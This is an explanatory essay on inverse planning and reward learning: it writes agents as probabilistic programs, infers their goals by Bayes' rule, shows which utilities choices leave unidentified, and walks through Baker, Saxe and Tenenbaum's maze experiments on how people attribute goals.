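# Agents as probabilistic programs: what utilities and inverse planning say about goals

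## Writing an agent as a program and inferring its goal

Inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. An observer starts with a model of how goals lead to actions, then uses Bayes' rule to judge how probable each candidate goal is given the observed actions. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people infer one another's intentions. A closely related method in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates preferences from records of choices.

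The method's model of an agent can be a short computer program that makes random choices. The program contains a utility function, which assigns numbers to states or actions, and a model of the world. It simulates what each action would lead to and chooses by expected utility. Questions about the content of a goal become unusually concrete because the goal is a few lines of code. One can check which outcomes the code picks out, how finely it distinguishes them, and which other code would have produced the same behaviour.

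### Probabilistic programs and conditioning

A probabilistic program contains random draws, so its results vary from run to run even on the same input, and the program defines a probability distribution over them. WebPPL, a small language that extends a subset of JavaScript, has all the operations an agent program needs. `flip(0.5)` tosses a fair coin, `uniformDraw` picks an item from a list with equal chances, and `Infer` takes a probabilistic program and returns the distribution of its results.

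Conditioning means restricting or reweighting the possible runs of a program by an observation, then drawing inferences from the result. The strict form, `condition`, discards every run in which a given statement is false. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, illustrates this with three fair coins, conditioning on exactly two heads. Three of the eight equally likely runs remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them, so its probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

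`factor` is gentler. It adds a number to the log-probability of a run, which multiplies the weight of that run by the exponential of the number, and `Infer` then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. For example:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var k = uniformDraw([0, 1, 2]);
  factor(2 * k);
  return k;
}});
```

Without the middle line, each value of `k` has probability 1/3. The middle line gives the values weights of exp(0) = 1, exp(2) = 7.4 and exp(4) = 54.6, which changes their probabilities to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. The program can still return 0, but rarely does.

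`Infer` can find such answers exactly by listing every run, or approximately by sampling. The simplest sampling method is to guess and check: run the program many times and keep the runs that satisfy the condition. The *Prologue* of Probabilistic Models of Cognition points out that this quickly becomes slow as the condition gets rarer. If three coins each land heads with probability 0.1, about one run in 36 has at least two heads. If the probability is 0.01, only about one run in 3,400 does. This is probably one reason so much work on inverse planning uses very small worlds, where listing every run is still practical.

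### A goal inside a program

The simplest agent in the textbook is Tom, who chooses between an Italian and a French restaurant and cares only about eating pizza. His program has a starting state, two actions, a transition function (which takes a state and an action and returns the next state) and a utility function. The Italian restaurant leads to pizza and the French one to steak frites. Pizza has utility 10 and everything else has 0. Tom takes the action whose result has the highest utility.

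Tom's utility function does not include restaurants. If the two kitchens swapped menus, he would walk to the French restaurant, while an agent with a utility of 10 for being in the Italian restaurant would still go there. The two agents behave identically tonight, and their behavior would differ only if the world changed.

One can also compute Tom's choice by drawing an action at random, conditioning on the result being pizza, and seeing which action remains. Researchers call this planning as inference. It works well enough when each action has one certain result, but it needs an amendment when results are uncertain. In the second version of the example, Tom cares about the quality of the meal, with utility −10 for a bad one, 6 for a good one and 8 for a spectacular one. Meals at the Italian restaurant are bad 20% of the time, good 60% and spectacular 20%. At the French restaurant, the figures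 are 5%, 90% and 5%. Conditioning on a spectacular meal would send Tom to the Italian restaurant 80% of the time, because it serves spectacular meals four times as often, and would ignore its bad meals. The average utility is 3.2 for the Italian restaurant and 5.3 for the French, so an agent that cares about all three outcomes should choose the French restaurant.

Replacing `condition` with `factor(alpha * expectedUtility(action))` gives the softmax rule, under which an action's weight grows exponentially with its expected utility. When the noise parameter α is 1, Tom picks the French restaurant with probability 0.89. He picks at random when α is 0, and gets closer to always picking the best option as α grows.

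The model includes mistakes mainly for the sake of the observer. A perfect maximiser never takes an inferior action, so if the observer assumed one, a single slip by a real person would permanently rule out that person's true goal. The textbook defends softmax as simple, easy to analyse and reasonably well supported by tests on human choices. Softmax also sensibly makes errors rare when the stakes are high. With α at 1 and two options, a gap of 2.1 in expected utility leaves an 11% chance of error, and a gap of 10 leaves about one chance in 22,000. But softmax errors are random, while much human error is systematic, as when someone always plans to start an assignment early and always finishes just before the deadline.

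### Planning around one's own later choices

Tom makes one choice and is done. Most behaviour worth explaining is a sequence, in which the value of acting now depends on what the agent will do next. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the basic sequential agent with two equations:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α EU_s[a])

EU_s[a] = U(s, a) + E[EU_s'[a']]

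C(a; s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. EU_s[a] is the expected utility of that action, which is the immediate utility U(s, a) plus the average expected utility of the next action. The average is over the next state s', given by the transition function, and the next action a', drawn from C. So the agent predicts its later choices with the same rule it uses to choose now.

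In code, each equation becomes a function, and each function calls the other:

```
var act = function(state, stepsLeft) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var option = uniformDraw(optionsAt(state));
    factor(alpha * EU(state, option, stepsLeft));
    return option;
  }});
};

var EU = function(state, option, stepsLeft) {
  var now = utility(state, option);
  return stepsLeft === 1 ? now : now + expectation(Infer({ model() {
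    var next = transition(state, option);
    var later = sample(act(next, stepsLeft - 1));
    return EU(next, later, stepsLeft - 1);
  }}));
};
```

`act` calls `EU` to evaluate each option. `EU` takes the utility of the current step, moves to the next state, calls `act` to get the agent's choice there, and adds the expected utility of what follows. The calls stop when no steps remain.

A two-step decision can be traced by hand. Bob, a character in the textbook, wants dinner after work. His utilities are 3 for a vegetarian salad bar, 2 for a noodle shop, 1 for a donut shop and −0.1 for each step of walking. This example uses a smaller map than the textbook's. From a junction, Bob can go left to a street where the noodle shop is the only place to eat, or right to a corner with the salad bar and a donut shop. We set α to 1 and apply the −0.1 only to the first step.

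The calculation works backward from the last choice. At the corner, Bob would choose between utilities of 3 and 1. The weights are exp(3) = 20.1 and exp(1) = 2.7, so he would enter the salad bar with probability 0.88 and the donut shop with probability 0.12. The expected utility at the corner is therefore 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76. Subtracting 0.1 for the walk gives turning right an expected utility of 2.66. Turning left leads to the noodle shop for certain, which gives 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The weights at the junction are exp(2.66) = 14.3 and exp(1.9) = 6.7, so Bob turns right with probability 0.68.

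The 2.76 depends on Bob's forecast of his own behaviour. Reaching the corner would be worth 3 if he expected to choose perfectly once there, and 2, the average of 3 and 1, if he expected to choose at random, which is no better than the noodle shop. An agent that mispredicted its later choices would assign the corner a different value and might turn the other way. Agents with hyperbolic discounting can make this mistake, because their preference between two rewards can flip as the rewards get closer.

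Without stored results, the recursion repeats work. If an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay, it can return to its starting point in two moves in three ways, and the program would compute the same plan from there three times. The number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Storing each result for reuse makes the running time polynomial in the number of states and the time available to the agent, and the textbook handles Bob's full street map this way.

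The finished computation gives a choice for every state the agent could be in, including states it would avoid. This complete rule is the agent's policy, and it depends on the world as well as on the utilities. Alice, another character in the textbook, is hiking near a steep hill. Her utilities are 10 for reaching the eastern peak, 1 for the western peak, −10 for falling down the hill and −0.1 for each step. In dry weather she takes the short route past the drop. If mud gives her a 10% chance of slipping sideways at each step, her first move is towards the long route, even though her utilities are the same. An observer who didn't know about the mud might well mistake this for a preference for longer walks.

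### Running the program in reverse

So far the goal has been an input and the action an output. The observer has the action and wants the goal, and Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did, which the agent program supplies. The second is the goal prior, the probability the observer assigns to each goal they consider possible before seeing any action.

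Suppose an observer sees Bob turn right at the junction and considers two possible goals. Under "salad first", his utilities are the ones above. Under "noodles first", the noodle shop is worth 3, the salad bar 2 and the donut shop 1. The observer knows the map, assumes that α is 1, and thinks the two goals are equally likely. For "noodles first", the same calculation gives the corner a value of 1.73 and a right turn a probability of 0.22.

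| Goal | Prior | P(right given goal) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad first | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Noodles first | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

One turn has moved the observer from even odds to roughly three to one in favor of "salad first". When Bob then walks into the salad bar, the posterior for "salad first" only rises from 0.76 to 0.79, because both versions of Bob prefer salad to donuts and would probably have gone in. The turn at the junction was more informative because the two versions of Bob would tend to go different ways there.

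As a program, the update puts the agent inside the observer:

```
Infer({ model() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['salad first', 'noodles first']);
  observe(act(goal, 'junction'), 'right');
  return goal;
}});
```

Here `act` takes the goal as an extra input. WebPPL's *Conditioning* describes `observe` as shorthand for drawing a value from a distribution and requiring it to equal the observed value. The outer `Infer` represents the observer's reasoning, and the `Infer` inside `act` represents Bob's. Probabilistic Models of Cognition's *Social cognition* recommends nesting them this way whenever we reason about another agent who is also reasoning.

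The 76% depends on the observer's assumptions about the noise level and the prior probability. If the observer assumes that α is 5, so that Bob rarely errs, the same right turn gives 99% for "salad first". An observer who started at 20% for "salad first" would end at 44% and still think noodles the more likely goal.

The list of candidate goals matters most, because the calculation can only assign probability to goals on it. If we add a third goal, a fondness for the view from the corner strong enough to make a right turn 99% likely, and give all three goals equal priors, "Salad first" drops to 36% and the view leads with 52%, although Bob has done nothing new. The equations allow such a goal because U(s, a) can assign utility to a place or a movement as well as to a meal. With candidates like these, more data of the same kind may not help, since some differences between utility functions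 never affect choices.

Evans and colleagues used the same rule to infer the whole agent: its beliefs about the world, its utilities, its noise level, how steeply it discounts the future, and whether it foresees its own changes of mind. They gave each component a uniform prior over a bounded range, divided the continuous ones into a grid, and listed every possibility. Inferring more components allows more explanations for each piece of behaviour. For example, a false belief about which shops are open might now explain a detour that only a preference could explain before.

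### Attributing goals and finding them

The idea began in psychology. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people understand actions by inverting a model in which agents tend to act rationally towards their goals, given the constraints around them. The model, set in a simple world of moving sprites, reproduced in outline several inferences that psychologists had found in infants too young to speak, and it fitted adults' numerical predictions in a new experiment. In 2008 Noah Goodman and colleagues introduced Church, a general-purpose language for probabilistic programs. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) stated the psychological theory more fully, and *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) combined the two lines of work by using probabilistic programs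 to model theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds. The online textbook followed, with chapters dated between 2016 and 2019. According to FHI, the Oxford institute where Evans worked, the textbook was meant to encourage richer models of human planning that include biases and limits.

The approach is still in use. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) uses language models to turn text and images into a symbolic model of the agent and its surroundings, then runs Bayesian inverse planning on that model. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) describe probabilistic models as the dominant way to formalise theory of mind. They argue, however, that a theory of mind is better understood as a whole programming language, such as their own memo, than as any single model.

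Most of this work tries to explain how observers judge what an agent's goal is. The experimenter shows people a moving figure, asks them what it wants, and compares their answers with the model's posterior over goals. The figure doesn't need to have a goal. If people reliably draw conclusions from too little evidence, a good model of attribution has to draw the same conclusions, and it would be less accurate as a model of their judgements if it corrected them.

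Evans and colleagues used the same mathematics for a different task, inferring what an agent actually wants. Their motivating cases include choosing which posts to show a user and identifying which jobs a person would find rewarding. For these purposes, a calculation that reproduces an observer's mistake has failed. Accurate prediction is not enough either. In their example, a person smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict every cigarette correctly and still wrongly include smoking among the things the person values.

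Inferred preferences are harder to check for a person than for a simulated agent, because the agent's programmer wrote its utility function and can compare it with the inferred one. Evans and colleagues asked human judges to explain the same walks that they gave to their algorithm, assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar situations. That assumption seems fair for a choice of lunch. But agreement with the judges is direct evidence only about how people attribute preferences. It is evidence about the walker's actual preferences only to the extent that the judges are right, and the comparison cannot reveal an error that the judges and the algorithm share. Evans and colleagues' slides for the paper describe the long-term aim as systems that help people with high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances, where the judges would have much less everyday experience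 to draw on.

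## A choice between two bars: what choices reveal about utilities

An agent program can be as small as one softmax choice between two options. Chandra and colleagues use such a program to introduce memo. In it, Ali picks a bar after work with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance). Suppose only two bars are within reach, the Fox and the Crown, and Ali's tastes stay the same. He goes to the Fox 73% of the time. An observer could watch him for any number of evenings and still recover little of his utility function.

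### Scale and constants

The softmax rule gives each bar a weight of exp(α × its utility). Dividing one weight by the other and taking logarithms gives

log(P(Fox) / P(Crown)) = α × (U(Fox) − U(Crown))

At 73% the odds are 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the observer knows that α times the utility difference is about 1. Observing more evenings would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal α and the utility difference separately. With α = 1 and a difference of 1, Ali would visit the Fox exactly as often as with α = 2 and a difference of 0.5. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like a highly irrational player with a lot at stake.

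Programs that seem to measure α usually have the utilities fixed in advance. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, a WebPPL tutorial, uses the restaurant choice from the previous section, where the French restaurant is worth 2.1 more than the Italian one. It infers α from about forty choices, all but three of them French, and the best-fitting value is about 1.2. Halving every utility would double the best-fitting α without changing the fit. But the tutorial's prior for α stops at 5, so dividing the utilities by ten would make the model fit badly only because the unit had changed.

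One remedy is to fix a unit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights on an option's attributes to sum to 1, which leaves exactly one noise level for each pattern of choices. This is a convention and adds no information about the person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating a person's noise level takes a calibration reward function. For Ali, the observer would need some choices between options whose utilities she already knows. For instance, she could assume that a euro is worth one unit to him and watch him choose between two identical bars with prices a euro apart. Changes in α are easier to detect. If Ali picks the Fox 88% of the time when he is relaxed and 73% when he is in a hurry, and his tastes are the same both times, then α is twice as high when he is relaxed, whatever its actual value.

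The utilities have no natural zero either. Adding 100 to the utility of both bars multiplies both weights by exp(100α), so their ratio stays the same. Ali could therefore enjoy every evening out or dread them all and still make the same choices between bars. To tell the difference, the observer would have to see how often he stays at home when he can, and even then she would learn only how the bars compare with home.

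A third bar lets the observer compare the sizes of the gaps in utility. If Ali prefers the Crown to the Harp 88% of the time, α times the difference in their utilities is 2, so the gap between the Crown and the Harp is twice the gap between the Fox and the Crown, whatever the value of α. This comparison is possible only because Ali makes mistakes. If he always took the better bar, the observer would learn only the order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy comparisons can therefore determine utilities more precisely than noiseless ones. They add that the result relies heavily on the precise form of the noise, which is a strong assumption to make about a real drinker.

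Ali's visits to the Crown may not be mistakes. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning sequences of choices among a few options, derive the softmax formula from an agent who never errs. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain the derivation in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Part of each option's value varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent can see that part but the observer can't. If the variations follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the observer sees softmax choices. Under this model, Ali prefers the Crown on 27% of evenings. The record of his visits fits both this model and the one in which he makes mistakes, so an observer can't tell from it whether a friend who steered him to the Fox every night would be correcting his errors or overruling his wishes.

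### Adding a potential to a sequence

Sequences of choices leave more freedom. Let Φ, called a potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the walk is over. To the utility of each step, add the potential of the state it leads to and subtract the potential of the state it starts from:

U'(s, a, s') = U(s, a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s)

The new utilities can look very different from the old ones, yet every choice probability stays the same. It is easiest to see why by starting at the end. On the last step Φ(s') is zero, so every action available in s loses the same amount, Φ(s), and the softmax probabilities there do not change. One step earlier, an action gains Φ(s') on arrival, but whatever the agent does next is now worth Φ(s') less. These cancel, and again only −Φ(s) remains. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives, for every state and action,

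EU'_s[a] = EU_s[a] − Φ(s)

Bob's walk to dinner shows how strange an equivalent goal can be. His salad bar was worth 3, the donut shop beside it 1 and the noodle shop on the other street 2, with −0.1 for the first step. If we give the corner with the salad bar a potential of 5 and every other state 0, turning right towards the corner has a utility of 4.9, entering the salad bar −2 and entering the donut shop −4. With these utilities, Bob loves the corner and dislikes both meals he can get there. But the salad bar is still worth 2 more than the donut shop, so he still picks it 88% of the time, and the corner is now worth 2.76 − 5 = −2.24 to him once he has arrived. The right turn is worth 4.9 − 2.24 = 2.66, exactly as before. His behaviour stays the same because he loses the 5 again whichever shop he enters. It would have changed if he had loved the view from the corner, since he could have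 enjoyed the view and then eaten as usual.

The construction comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999), which also allows for discounting by multiplying Φ(s') by the discount factor. The paper proves that adding potential terms preserves the best policy, and that any other addition may change it unless we assume more about the environment. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy if all routes have the same number of steps, or if the task never ends. But if Bob can choose between a short walk and a long one, an extra 0.5 per step makes the long walk more attractive.

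It is also possible to work out exactly how much freedom remains. Rawat and Rust give the economists' result, which is the two-bar equation again with the value of an action, including everything expected to follow it, in place of the utility of a bar. With the noise level set to 1,

log(P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, written EU_s[a] in Bob's program. The observer can recover every difference between the values of two actions in the same state, but never their overall level. If there are ten states with two actions each, unlimited data give her ten independent probabilities, and she needs twenty utilities. One number per state is missing, and choosing those ten numbers amounts to choosing Φ.

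One way to fill the gap is to set the utility of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. In the economists' model this reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats it as an especially simple member of the set of utility functions that fit. But it leaves out any distant goal. It would explain why someone walks across town to a bar by their liking for each turn along the way, not by a desire to reach the bar.

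Economists usually fill the gap by assuming they know the utility of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments, in which Lee and colleagues assumed that stopping always had a utility of zero. That is plausible for someone closing an app. But Rawat and Rust call the general assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly and then mispredict what people do when conditions change.

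### What the state description leaves out

So far, each bar has been a single item with a single utility. If the program's state records only which bar Ali is in, its utility function can rank the Fox above the Crown, but it can't represent a preference for music or low prices. This limitation differs from the one with α, where the observer could write down both explanations but had no evidence to choose between them.

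The author of the program chooses which terms go into an agent's utility before any data arrive. In Chandra and colleagues' example, Ali's utility is quality minus distance, while another character, Zoe, has a utility of quality minus price. An observer using Ali's formula could not conclude that he is stingy, whichever bars he visited, because the formula has no term for price. If he were thrifty and the cheaper bars were also closer, she would mistake his thrift for a dislike of walking.

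Suppose the Fox has live music and low prices, while the Crown has neither, and that the observer now adds both attributes to the state. The 73% fits an Ali who gives music a utility of 1 and ignores prices, an Ali who does the reverse, and an Ali who gives each attribute 0.5. It even fits an Ali who gives music 3 and low prices −2, since only the sum matters. Watching him choose between the same two bars for another year would not help. Two more bars would: the Harp, which has music and high prices, and the Mill, which is quiet and cheap. With α at 1, the three simpler explanations predict:

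| Choice | Only music matters | Only low prices matter | Both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox over Crown | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Harp over Crown | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| Harp over Mill | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The choice between the Harp and the Mill is the most informative because it forces a trade-off between music and low prices. More generally, *The Missing Coefficients* states that choices determine the weights on the attributes if the differences between the options span all the attributes. This means that every attribute, and every fixed combination of attributes, must differ between the options in at least one choice. A town where every music bar is cheap and every quiet bar is expensive cannot meet this condition, however many bars it has.

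The condition applies only to the attributes on the list, and it assumes that a bar's utility is the sum of their utilities. Ali may care about music only when the drinks are cheap. Or he may not care about music and just follow friends who like bands. Adding "friends present" to the state would let the program represent that goal, but this attribute would also have to vary separately from the others.

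Outside constraints can also look like a taste. If Ali has no preference between the Fox and the Crown, but the Crown is full on 46% of evenings, he will be in the Fox 73% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the Crown fills up will infer the same utility difference as before. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn of this problem in transport research, where models build the utility of a route from attributes such as travel time, cost and number of turns. A flexible utility function can absorb the effects of unavailable routes, congestion and errors in the recorded journeys, and still predict the observed trips well.

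### Carrying utilities to a new environment

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer will use the utilities for. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every utility function that fits the data would lead to the same result. An observer who wants to recommend one of the two bars to Ali only needs to know that he prefers the Fox. Doubling the utilities, adding a constant or adding a potential doesn't change that recommendation. Much practical work is similar. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%, by its own measure. Recommending routes on a familiar network requires ranking them correctly, but doesn't require measuring how much anyone enjoys driving.

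The scale matters once the observer compares people. Say Ali and Zoe want to spend an evening together. When choosing alone, he picks the Fox 73% of the time and she picks the Crown 88% of the time. If α is 1 for both, her preference is twice as strong as his, and the Crown has the higher total utility. If her α is 4 and his is still 1, her preference is only half as strong as his, and the Fox has the higher total. The observer can't tell from these choices which is true.

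Potential terms can lead to wrong predictions when the effects of actions change. Suppose roadworks divert Bob's right turn into the noodle street, so that both turns lead to the same shop. The original Bob would turn right half the time. If the observer has recorded the extra 5 as a utility for turning right, her model predicts that he turns right 99% of the time. If she has recorded it as a utility for arriving at the corner, her model correctly predicts 50%, because the diverted turn never reaches the corner. But this second model fails if the shops at the corner close and the walk ends there. The Bob in the model then keeps the 5, with no meal to cancel it, so the model predicts that he goes to the empty corner 95% of the time, while the original Bob would go only 12% of the time.

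In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust also describe, Fu and colleagues showed a failure of this kind in a simulated four-legged ant. They trained the ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. With one method, GAIL, the inferred reward depended on how the original body moved, and the ant failed completely. With another, AIRL, which learns a potential term separately and discards it, the ant developed a new crawling gait. However, AIRL's guarantee holds only when the result of every action is certain and utilities depend only on the state. Bob's utilities don't meet the second condition if he minds walking.

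Uncertain results add another ambiguity, because choices depend only on the average utility of an action's possible results. Suppose a band plays at the Fox on half of all evenings, and Ali never knows in advance and always stays once he is inside. If α is 1 and the Crown's utility is 0, his choosing the Fox 73% of the time means that its average utility is 1. He might assign 2 to an evening with the band and 0 to a quiet one, or the reverse. If the Fox then hires a band for every evening, he will go there 88% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. If he instead assigns −1 to the band and 3 to quiet, he will go only 27% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's results change, and utilities may depend on those results, the old behaviour is compatible with any value for that action in the new environment.

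For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024) seem right to separate two uses of the method in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the aim is to have a machine copy an expert, the inferred preferences only need to help it do that, even if they aren't the expert's own. Someone who wants to know what a person is after needs the person's actual preferences, and will probably want an answer that also holds in situations the person hasn't faced yet.

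The same changes that expose a wrong utility function can help correct it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing a softmax-like agent with the same utilities in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover those utilities up to a constant. Observing the agent under two different discount rates can also be enough. For Bob, the roadworks would help, since a 50% rate of right turns would rule out the model that predicted 99%. For Ali, we would need to observe some evenings when the Fox announces the band in advance. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, no amount of expert behaviour can determine the remaining constant. Changing the environment also doesn't separate α from the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility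 and halving α gives the same choices in both environments.

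## Figures in a maze: goals as places to reach

Ali's utility function gave each bar a number. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used a simpler kind of goal, a place that a figure in a maze is trying to reach. They asked people where the figure was heading and compared their answers with those of several inverse planning models. The models use the same planner but different goal priors, so the comparison shows how much an inferred goal depends on what the observer thinks a goal can be.

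### Expecting an efficient route

The paper draws on two older accounts of how people explain behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. György Gergely and other psychologists proposed a simpler version for infants, the teleological stance, which leaves out beliefs. An infant who takes this stance expects an agent to take an efficient route to its goal, given the obstacles in the way.

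Baker and colleagues' 2005 paper describes the experiments behind this proposal. Some infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, while others watched the same jump with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw the circle either go straight to the object or make the same jump, with no obstacle present. Infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the jump, which suggests it surprised them. The other infants looked equally long at both. They had already seen the circle jump for no apparent reason, so they had less evidence that its only goal was to reach the object.

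In another study, infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied the head press if her hands had been free. Only a few did if she had been using her hands to hold a blanket around herself, and the rest pressed the box by hand. The infants seem to have treated using the head as part of the goal only when she could easily have used her hands.

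### The planner

The 2009 model turns the teleological stance into a calculation. The world is a grid, and at each step the figure can stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall doesn't block. Until it reaches its goal, its utility function is

U(s, a) = −(length of the move)

Each move lowers the figure's utility by its length, which is 1 for a straight move and √2 for a diagonal one. Staying still also lowers it by 1, so the figure gains nothing by waiting. These deductions stop once the figure reaches the goal. The expected utility of a move is therefore minus the sum of its length and the expected deductions for the rest of the journey.

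The figure chooses its moves by the softmax rule. When the noise parameter α is 2, a move that wastes one unit of distance is about exp(2) = 7.4 times less likely than the best move. When α is 0.5, it is about 1.6 times less likely. The model assumes that the figure knows the whole maze, so explaining a detour by a false belief requires the larger model in the next section.

Baker and colleagues solved the planning problem by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each square from the values of the squares it leads to. One can also write the planner as an agent program, with the same `act` and `EU` functions that Bob used. *MDP planning and inverse planning*, a notebook in the memo language, does something similar for a 21 by 21 maze with possible goals in two opposite corners. The notebook also sets the noise parameter α to 2, but a wasted step there lowers utility by only 0.1.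 Such a step is just exp(0.2) ≈ 1.2 times less likely than the best move, so the same α describes a much more erratic walker.

### Three goal priors and a shortcut

The 2009 paper compares three goal priors, called M1, M2 and M3. Each takes only a few lines of code:

```
// M1: one fixed goal
var fixedGoal = function() {
  return uniformDraw(markedPlaces);
};

// M2: after each action, the goal may change
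var nextGoal = function(goal) {
  return flip(gamma) ? uniformDraw(markedPlaces) : goal;
};

// M3: there may be a subgoal on the way
var goalsInOrder = function() {
  var end = uniformDraw(markedPlaces);
  return flip(kappa) ? [uniformDraw(squares), end] : [end];
};
```

The paper opens with a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns round and runs the other way. Under M1 she has one destination and is walking there erratically. Under M2 she has changed her mind about where to go. Under M3 she may have had an errand, such as posting a letter, and is now hurrying to her next destination. Her movements are the same in each case, but an observer who uses M1 can't conclude that she changed her mind or ran an errand, because M1 allows her only one destination.

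M2 becomes M1 when γ, the probability that the goal changes after each action, is 0. When γ is 1, the figure draws a new goal after every action, so only its latest move gives any information about its current goal. Baker and colleagues call this case H. It represents the heuristic that a figure probably wants whatever it has just moved towards, and they included it to test whether people need anything as elaborate as inverse planning.

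### A gap in the wall

In Experiment 1, 16 participants from MIT watched a small circle move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, leaving a trail. The instructions described the circle as an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, with A in the top right corner, B in the bottom right, and C in one of four positions. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, with a gap in the middle in some mazes. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 36 combinations of maze and path gave 99 different clips.

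When the wall was solid, a figure heading for either A or B had to go over the top, so this movement did not help participants tell the two goals apart. When the wall had a gap, the figure made exactly the same moves, but participants gave B a much lower probability as soon as it started going over the top. A figure heading for B would probably have taken the shortcut through the gap.

A route the figure doesn't take can affect what we infer about its goal. Suppose α is 1, goals A and B are equally likely at first, and the figure must go either over the wall or through a gap in it. If going over the wall is 2 units longer than using the gap when the goal is B, and 1 unit shorter when the goal is A, the figure goes over with probability 0.12 if it is heading for B and 0.73 if it is heading for A. Seeing it go over therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 86%. If we fill in the gap,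 the figure has to go over the wall whichever goal it has, so seeing it do so leaves the probability of A at 50%.

The goal prior determines how long this evidence lasts. Suppose the figure next makes three moves that suit A and B equally well, then one that is five times as likely if it wants B. The probability of A changes as follows:

| Goal prior | After passing the gap | After three neutral moves | After the move towards B |
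|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 86% | 86% | 55% |
| M2, γ = 0.25 | 86% | 65% | 24% |
| H, latest move only | 86% | 50% | 17% |

Participants' ratings changed in the same way as M2's. After a figure had passed the gap and made some moves consistent with both goals, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. One clear step towards B then reversed their judgement. H couldn't reproduce their continued higher rating of A, and M1 couldn't reproduce the reversal.

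Across all the clips, M2's predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, and H's correlated at 0.96. M2 fit best at α = 2.0 and γ = 0.25. The models predict nearly the same ratings for most clips, and all of H's large errors came at two points just after the wall in the mazes with a gap. The ratings at those two points are good evidence that people remember the earlier part of the path, even though the overall correlations are so close.

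### Judging the past and predicting the future

Experiment 2 used similar paths, but its 16 participants saw each path to the end before rating which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. M1 and M3 did poorly because they explain a whole path by one final goal and so predict the same ratings at every point along it, while people's ratings varied. M2 did best again, this time with more noise and more frequent changes of goal (α = 0.5 and γ = 0.65).

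The task probably helped M2. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that asking what the alien wanted at a particular moment suggests it may have wanted something else at another. The instructions also said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. M3's poor score also seems to depend partly on technical choices. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier version of the work, reports a correlation of up to 0.78 for a subgoal model on the same kind of task, compared with 0.58 in 2009. But the model with changing goals performed best in both versions.

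Experiment 3 tested whether people infer subgoals. Its 23 participants watched an alien walk to a single marked goal from several starting points. After each walk, they judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. One route went straight to the goal, and the other passed through a square that might have been a subgoal on the earlier walks.

A long enough list of subgoals can explain any path perfectly, so M3 relies on its prior to avoid inferring subgoals that aren't there. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a subgoal, spread evenly over the 136 squares of the grid used in this experiment. Before any walk is observed, the odds of a subgoal at one particular square are 1 to 136 against no subgoal at all. If each walk is 20 times as likely with that subgoal as with none, the probability of that subgoal, compared with no subgoal, is 13% after one walk, 75% after two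 and 98% after three.

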